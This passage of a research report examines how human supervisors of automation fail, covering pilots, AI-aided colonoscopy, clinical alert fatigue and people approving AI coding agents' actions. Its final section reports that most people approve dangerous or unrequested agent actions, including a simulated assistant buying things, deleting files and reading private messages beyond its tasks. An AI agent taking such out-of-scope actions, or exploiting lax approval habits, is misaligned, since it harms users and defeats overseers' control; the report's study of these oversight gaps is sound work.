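| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
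| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many were slow to work out what it was or let the aircraft drift while diagnosing it. The airspeed fault resembled the one that began the Air France 447 accident. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most two warnings, and the other half set off between four and 13.

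Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates keep their thinking skills, while those whose thoughts wander lose them. If so, attentive monitoring would be a form of practice. But weaker pilots may just find it harder to concentrate, and a study of 16 people is too small to show which explanation is right.

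Later work suggests that hand-flying skills fade too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand without guidance bars. Long-haul pilots, who get few chances to practise landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, and a pilot can become less precise without making errors that large.

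In January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. Later that year, a working group of FAA and industry experts reported weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, including their recovery from stalls and their handling of the aircraft just after the automation disconnects. In 2022, the FAA published broader guidance on manual flying and monitoring. Casner's results suggest that hand-flying alone is not enough, since a pilot who follows the guidance bars along a computer-drawn route does not practise navigation or diagnosis.

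### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without the software once they had started using it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

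Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

| | Before AI | After AI, software off | After AI, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

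The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

The clinics chose at random when to use the software, but not when to introduce it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the extra work might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. The researchers had no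 data on how long doctors spent looking. They adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, although the patients seen after the software was introduced were somewhat younger. The clinics with the highest initial rates saw the largest falls, which could happen by chance if they had started with an unusually good few months.

Loss of practice probably doesn't explain the decline, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software and so had almost as much unaided practice as before. Their detection rate with the software on was also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly, which is odd because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such software raises detection by 8.1 points. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less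 motivated and focused without it. This would be a change of habit, which people can reverse much faster than they can rebuild a lost skill.

### Attempts to find the effect again

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times those before (95% confidence interval, 0.76 to 1.12). A modest decline is therefore possible,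 but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely.

Differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors in their study, who may never have come to depend on it. And a measure that leaves out small polyps could miss a decline in finding them.

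*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the software arrived continued to improve in unassisted examinations, while those who had found fewer showed no significant change. However, ordinary experience gained over the three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

In a reply to letters about the Polish study, the researchers described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. A convincing trial would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for months, then test both groups without AI. Both groups would face the same changes in patients and workload.

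### Learning with the machine already there

Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas without help, but many programmers now learn with an AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower (0.74 standard deviations) on a later test without it, and were not significantly faster during the task. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

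*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who did not. On one task, the ChatGPT users took an average of 5.9 minutes and the others took 11.4. Right after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT users could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. It is unsurprising that students forget code they didn't write, and this does not prove that they can't program, but it would matter if they had to fix that code when it failed.

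AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

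The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps more often with the software (39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%), but in the adjusted results they did no better afterwards than they had before using it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees taught with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. None of these studies followed learners long enough to show whether they ever reach the level of people who trained without AI.

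### Whether practice restores the skill

Scheduled practice without AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. The clinics in the Polish study switched AI off for nearly half of their examinations, so if the decline was real and AI caused it, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors who wrote in response to the study recommended sessions with AI switched off, particularly for trainees. Those sessions may need to include feedback, for example a second examination that shows the doctor what they missed.

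Simulators let pilots practise faults that are too dangerous or too rare to rehearse in the air. But in Casner's study, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better on the three faults than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines drill a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but learn little about diagnosing faults in general. Varied practice may help more. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had trained on varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a new surprise than those who had trained on predictable ones.

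This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a simulator test given soon after training. Real emergencies are too rare to show whether trained crews handle them better. A stronger study would train crews in different ways and test them months later with an unannounced fault, during a session they believed had another purpose.

Periodic testing can find people whose skills have declined, but ordinary work may not provide enough data. Detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, takes about 820 unassisted examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. A clinic would do better to test a doctor on recorded examinations in which experts have already marked the adenomas. Recordings can test whether a doctor recognises an adenoma on screen, but not whether they steer the camera well enough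 to bring it into view.

### Skills that can safely lapse

In one of the letters about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the loss may not matter and call it "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can attend to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They compare this to calculators and autopilots, but add that hospitals must preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, working badly or misleading them.

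Whether patients gain overall depends on how often doctors have to work without the machine. Suppose AI raises detection by the 8.1 points in the meta-analysis, while unaided detection falls by 6.0 points. If AI is unavailable for a share *f* of examinations, patients gain on average when

8.1 × (1 − f) > 6.0 × f

or when *f* is below about 57%. However, Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in those trials may already have become worse without AI, which would make AI look better than it is. If the whole 6.0-point fall had already happened in those trials, AI would beat the doctors' original performance by only 2.1 points, and *f* would have to be below about 26%. Clinics where the software rarely fails would meet either limit. In the Polish study itself, detection with AI was lower than it had been before, so the data do not show that patients gained.

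This calculation counts every missed adenoma equally and assumes that the doctor knows when the software is off. It does not suit aviation, where a single failure can kill everyone on board. A pilot can reasonably forget how to navigate by radio beacon if the aircraft has a second, independent computer that can do it. But the pilot still needs to be able to recognise false airspeed readings, because those readings can also disconnect the autopilot and leave the pilot to fly without it. A skill can safely lapse only if something else can do the job when the machine fails, and if a person or another system will detect the failure. Otherwise the organisation has to maintain the skill or stop counting the supervisor as a backup.

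## Alerts that clinicians learn to ignore

Supervisors who are out of practice or looking elsewhere depend on the machine to warn them of problems. When a doctor orders a drug, for example, the hospital's prescribing software checks it against the patient's record and may interrupt with a warning about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. Other software warns that a patient may soon deteriorate. Doctors override most drug alerts, meaning they dismiss the warning and continue with the order.

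In alert fatigue, clinicians respond less to alerts because there are many and most do not matter. One possible cause is overload, when clinicians get more alerts than they have time to consider. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (2022) cites a survey in which doctors dealt with about 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them, or less than a minute each. Another possible cause is learned disbelief, when clinicians find that a system is usually wrong or irrelevant and stop taking it seriously, even if it rarely interrupts them. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts in the records system caused no fatigue because they were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. Fewer alerts would relieve overload, but clinicians who have stopped believing a system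 would need to see it be right before they took it seriously again.

### Why most alerts are wrong

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F, and the base rate p, which is the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (H × p) / [H × p + F × (1 − p)]

Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It raises 16 true alerts for the 20 patients who have the condition and 98 false alerts for the 980 who don't, so only about 14% of its alerts are correct. Most are false because there are 49 patients without the condition for every one who has it. If 20% of the patients had the condition, the same system would raise 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, and two-thirds of its alerts would be correct.

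A hospital worried about the four missed patients could lower the alert threshold. Suppose the system then catches 95% of cases but wrongly flags 25% of the other patients.

| Per 1,000 patients | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 16 | 19 |
| Missed patients | 4 | 1 |
| False alerts | 98 | 245 |
| PPV | 14% | 7% |

The lower threshold produces 49 more false alerts for each extra patient it catches. That may be worthwhile if the condition is deadly and a check takes a minute, but only if clinicians keep checking. If they act on 90% of alerts at the original threshold and 60% at the lower one, they help 14.4 patients at the original threshold and only 11.4 at the lower one. Designers can also go too far in reducing false alarms, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking for a second to avoid them.

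### Overrides are common but often correct

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug-safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, and cited other recent studies with override rates of 91% to 96%.

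These figures alone are a poor measure of safety, because doctors with the same override rate can miss very different numbers of important alerts. Suppose two doctors each get 100 alerts, of which 10 matter, and each overrides 92. The first accepts eight of the important alerts and misses two. The second accepts eight alerts at random and on average misses about nine important ones, which puts patients in danger.

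A doctor may have good reasons to override an alert. If the alert warns of a drug interaction, the patient may have taken both drugs together for years, or the doctor may already have ordered blood tests to watch for the interaction. Isaac, Weissman and Davis found in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009) that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had taken the drug before. Allergy records are also often unreliable. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026), a clinical review, reports that hospital doctors override more than 90% of allergy alerts and consider most of those overrides appropriate.

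A doctor's own opinion of whether an override was appropriate is weak evidence, since someone who dismissed an important alert without reading it would probably still call the override appropriate. In stronger studies, pharmacists or doctors who did not write the prescription judge the override from the patient's chart. These reviewers need to ask whether the alert was factually correct and whether it mattered for this patient, as Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) did in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*. A warning that two drugs interact can be true but useless if the patient is taking a harmless dose. Reviewers can also make mistakes, because charts do not record everything the prescriber knew.

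Studies in which experts judged whether overrides were appropriate have found some evidence that unimportant alerts make clinicians miss important ones. In a study of interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

### Repeated reminders

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied what causes alert fatigue. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians received at health centres in and around New York City. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

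Clinicians with more patients or more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders, but acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per appointment. The fall is relative, so if clinicians who get three reminders per appointment accept 20% of them, those who get four would accept 14% and those who get five about 10%. Adding reminders would therefore reduce the total number accepted per appointment, from 0.6 to 0.56 to 0.49. However, the study compared different clinicians, so it does not prove that removing a reminder would reverse the effect. Clinicians with many reminders may also have had patients who were harder to treat.

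Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and almost a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of overload, because dismissing them takes effort. The result would fit equally well if clinicians had learned to disbelieve the alerts, or if they had made a sensible decision the first time and saw no reason to change it.

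The researchers also tested for desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert simply because it is familiar. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and an earlier study found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

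### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the sepsis model based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. According to NEJM Journal Watch, only 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the patients with sepsis it flagged had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not, so the model raised alerts in about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

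Epic responded that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). This is a fair point about the false alarms, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

The model's alerts may also have repeated what doctors already suspected. A later study, described by HealthITAnalytics, found that the model was about 53% accurate, close to chance, when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Test orders probably indicate that a clinician is worried about infection, and the model may have been relying on that signal.

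Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first trained the new version on its own patients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating patients with sepsis from those without, and the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at Tufts Medicine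 with a version that had not been trained on local patients.

| Evaluation | Version | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 62% | 14.5% |

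Wong and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 60% of cases to compare sites. The studies defined sepsis in slightly different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still wrong because sepsis is rare. At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis and the model wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, rates similar to those in the invented example above.

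These percentages make the alerts look more accurate than a doctor on the ward would find them. They are based either on whether a flagged patient developed sepsis at any point in the stay or on only the highest score shortly before sepsis began. A doctor who receives an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to develop sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each score, the PPV fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues found that clinicians would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

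Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. At a positive predictive value of 4%, a doctor has about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of seeing 20 alerts in a row without a correct one. After that, the doctor could reasonably stop believing the alerts, even if the next patient needs antibiotics immediately. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

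### Silencing and removing alerts

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the system for a while after each one. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts, though it would not make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same silence reduced the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without, from 0.62 to 0.53, because an early false alert can suppress a later one that matters. Almost three-quarters of the sepsis cases in their study began within 12 hours of admission, so a single false alert on arrival could silence the system for most of the dangerous period. It might be safer to let the system send an alert during the silence if the score rises sharply, but a hospital would have to test how many false alerts this brought back.

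Hospitals can also remove alerts that clinicians nearly always override. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate at a children's hospital fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The share of alerts they accepted doubled, but this could have happened without any change in their behaviour. If they accepted seven out of 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always ignored, they would accept seven out of 50, or 14%. Removing those alerts would still save time. To show that it reduced fatigue, researchers would need to find that pharmacists responded to the same important alerts more often than before.

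Clinicians also find it hard to agree on which alerts are useless. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists at a Dutch hospital which common alerts the hospital could safely switch off. The researchers found that switching alerts off hospital-wide was problematic, because doctors differed in their knowledge of drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients. A warning that a cardiologist finds obvious may be new to a surgeon. Some of the participants' reasons for removing alerts were also questionable on safety grounds.

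### Severity levels and required responses

Many systems sort alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor. The warfarin study suggests this could help, since it linked inappropriate overrides to noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. But the narrative review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found only single-hospital evidence that severity levels, required justifications and AI filters are feasible.

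For serious alerts, the software can require the doctor to do something before continuing. The strictest form is a hard stop, which blocks the order. *SimClinician* (2025) reports that hard stops often lead to unsafe workarounds, while prompts for a brief justification have reduced inappropriate prescribing. The justifications may be poor, however. At six US Veterans Affairs medical centres, prescribers who overrode interaction alerts rarely entered a reason that helped the pharmacist checking the order. A required response may still work by making doctors pause, but doctors who face it 50 times a day will probably learn to fill in the box without thinking.

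### Filters run by pharmacists and AI

A hospital can have pharmacists check alerts before they reach doctors. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a study in which this raised the PPV from 20.1% to 71%. Doctors then see mostly useful alerts, but pharmacists see all the false ones and can become fatigued too. Pharmacists at the children's hospital were overriding 93% of alerts before the cleanup. The hybrid system in the 2026 paper was designed for pharmacists and had a PPV between 14% and 57%, so it still depends on their willingness to review many false alerts.

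AI can also filter alerts by comparing a prescription with the patient's history and with what doctors usually prescribe. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where a machine-learning system called MedAware raised about one-hundredth as many alerts as the older rule-based system. The new alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. That is a large improvement if it refers to the total number of changes, but if it refers to changes per alert, the total fell by more than 90%. For example, 10,000 old alerts with a 1% change rate would produce 100 changes, while 100 new alerts with an 8% change rate would produce eight. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but others may have prevented harm.

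In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. The system was therefore finding new problems as well as removing noise. However, reviewers cannot tell how many dangerous prescriptions it missed unless they also check a sample of prescriptions that triggered no alert.

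Newer AI filters have had less realistic tests. The review of penicillin allergies describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads notes about past reactions and whether the patient has since tolerated the drug. HELIOT outperformed ordinary rule-based alerts, but the test used synthetic patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that filters trained at one organisation may not work at another, and that those trained on clinicians' responses to alerts may repeat bad decisions. For example, if tired doctors have dismissed a useful warning for years, the filter may learn to hide it from all clinicians.

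Ancker and colleagues cite research linking overrides of important drug alerts to medication errors and deaths. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found that frequent false alarms led hospital staff to ignore alarms that could have signalled deterioration, and in some cases to switch them off. Hospitals that remove or filter alerts should therefore keep recording them in the background, so they can check whether patients came to harm after a warning that no one saw.

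## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a command line or an email account, to carry out a task for its user. People who supervise agents often have to judge actions they did not choose, whereas a doctor who dismisses a drug alert wrote the prescription themselves. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer.

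The driver of a Level 2 car watches one scene and may have two seconds to react. An agent's supervisor mostly reads text, and a request for permission stays on the screen until they answer it. They have to work out what a command would do, whether the task needs it and whether they could undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

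Supervisors may also oversee several agents at once. In *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. Someone who works like this is limited by how much they can read and understand, and hardly by how fast they react.

### Prompts, plans, interruptions and reviews

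Developers supervise agents in four main ways, and many combine them.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What can get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each action | Allows or refuses each command or file change | A harmful command among many routine ones |
| Approval of a plan | Reads the proposed approach before work starts | Steps that the plan leaves out or the agent adds later |
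| Automatic approval with interruption | Lets the agent run and stops it if something looks wrong | Anything that happens faster than the person can read |
| Review afterwards | Reads the finished work | Damage that the agent has already done |

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. One had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

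### How carefully people read the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the override rates of hospital alerts, this figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They may think harder about plans, or they may disagree with them more often because there are many reasonable ways to write a program and few reasons to refuse a command that lists files.

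In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Prompts that users switch off can still do indirect harm if a company continues to say that a person approves every action its product takes.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people who do answer prompts would catch a dangerous one. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

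The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers with their own files at risk might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of repetition. If Anthropic did not fix in advance how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous command, those who reached 50 may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and the prompt could be an effective safeguard only if these objections explained most of those approvals.

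Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Of the 107 people Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). The experiment suggests that they may overestimate how well this extra scrutiny works, although its participants were different people.

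Approving prompts without reading them can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gets 100 prompts a day, needs a minute to understand each one, and that one command in 5,000 would do serious damage. Reading every prompt would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, or about 83 hours for each dangerous command. Whether the reading is worthwhile depends on how bad the damage would be, and the developer can't tell that without reading the prompt.

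Some approval prompts are too unclear to help even a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

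### Prompts in plain language

Unclear commands are only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested plainly worded approval prompts on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action.

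That group approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. They were most willing to let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight (88%) and least willing to let it post publicly that they were travelling (21%). About a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet or read their private messages. They also refused about 6% of the necessary actions.

Signal detection formulas give a rough idea of why. A hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6% give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means that people could distinguish necessary actions from unnecessary ones fairly well but were reluctant to refuse. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, they would have blocked about 82% of the unnecessary actions and refused about 18% of the necessary ones. However, people may have welcomed some of the unnecessary actions, and approving an unrequested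 phone call is a different kind of mistake from approving the deletion of a database.

People took about eight seconds per decision (142 seconds for 18 actions), which is enough time to read a sentence but not to check it against anything else.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. A second group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action. When asked, they approved 67% of the unnecessary actions. Counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked, 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided every time.

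The people with rules approved more even though they saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average instead of 18), so fatigue from the number of prompts cannot explain the result. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but the study did not test this, and some of them joined after random assignment had ended. People in every group reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much protection they have.

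### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Developers give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who joined Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.

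Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop checking every action and intervene when something goes wrong. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. In most of these cases the user was steering the work, which doesn't show that the same person would notice a harmful command among hundreds that ran automatically.

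The figures also do not show how any individual changed. A new user needed about five sessions a day for five months to reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Long and difficult tasks still need people. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In sessions with outside users, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, but the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds.

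Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people were involved least often in the work that was hardest to check. Claude itself made these judgements, usually from a single action and its context. They cannot show whether the person involved read anything.

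### Review after the work is done

Software teams have long had another safeguard. A developer submits a change to shared code as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Agents make pull requests much quicker to write but not much quicker to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, developers produced 44.3 pull requests a month each, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

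| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, company-wide | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who reviewed | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The load on each reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Most of the extra work was approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. If reviewers had read all the extra code as closely as before, one would expect them to comment more, although a reviewer can also read code carefully and approve it without comment.

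The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

Code quality did not visibly collapse in the study by He and colleagues. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have caught few serious bugs before, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. Developers may also have left in faults that will cause trouble later. The researchers say their measures miss incidents, many defects and how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was keen on AI and gave its staff unlimited use of the tools, so other firms may see smaller increases in output and less strain on reviewers.

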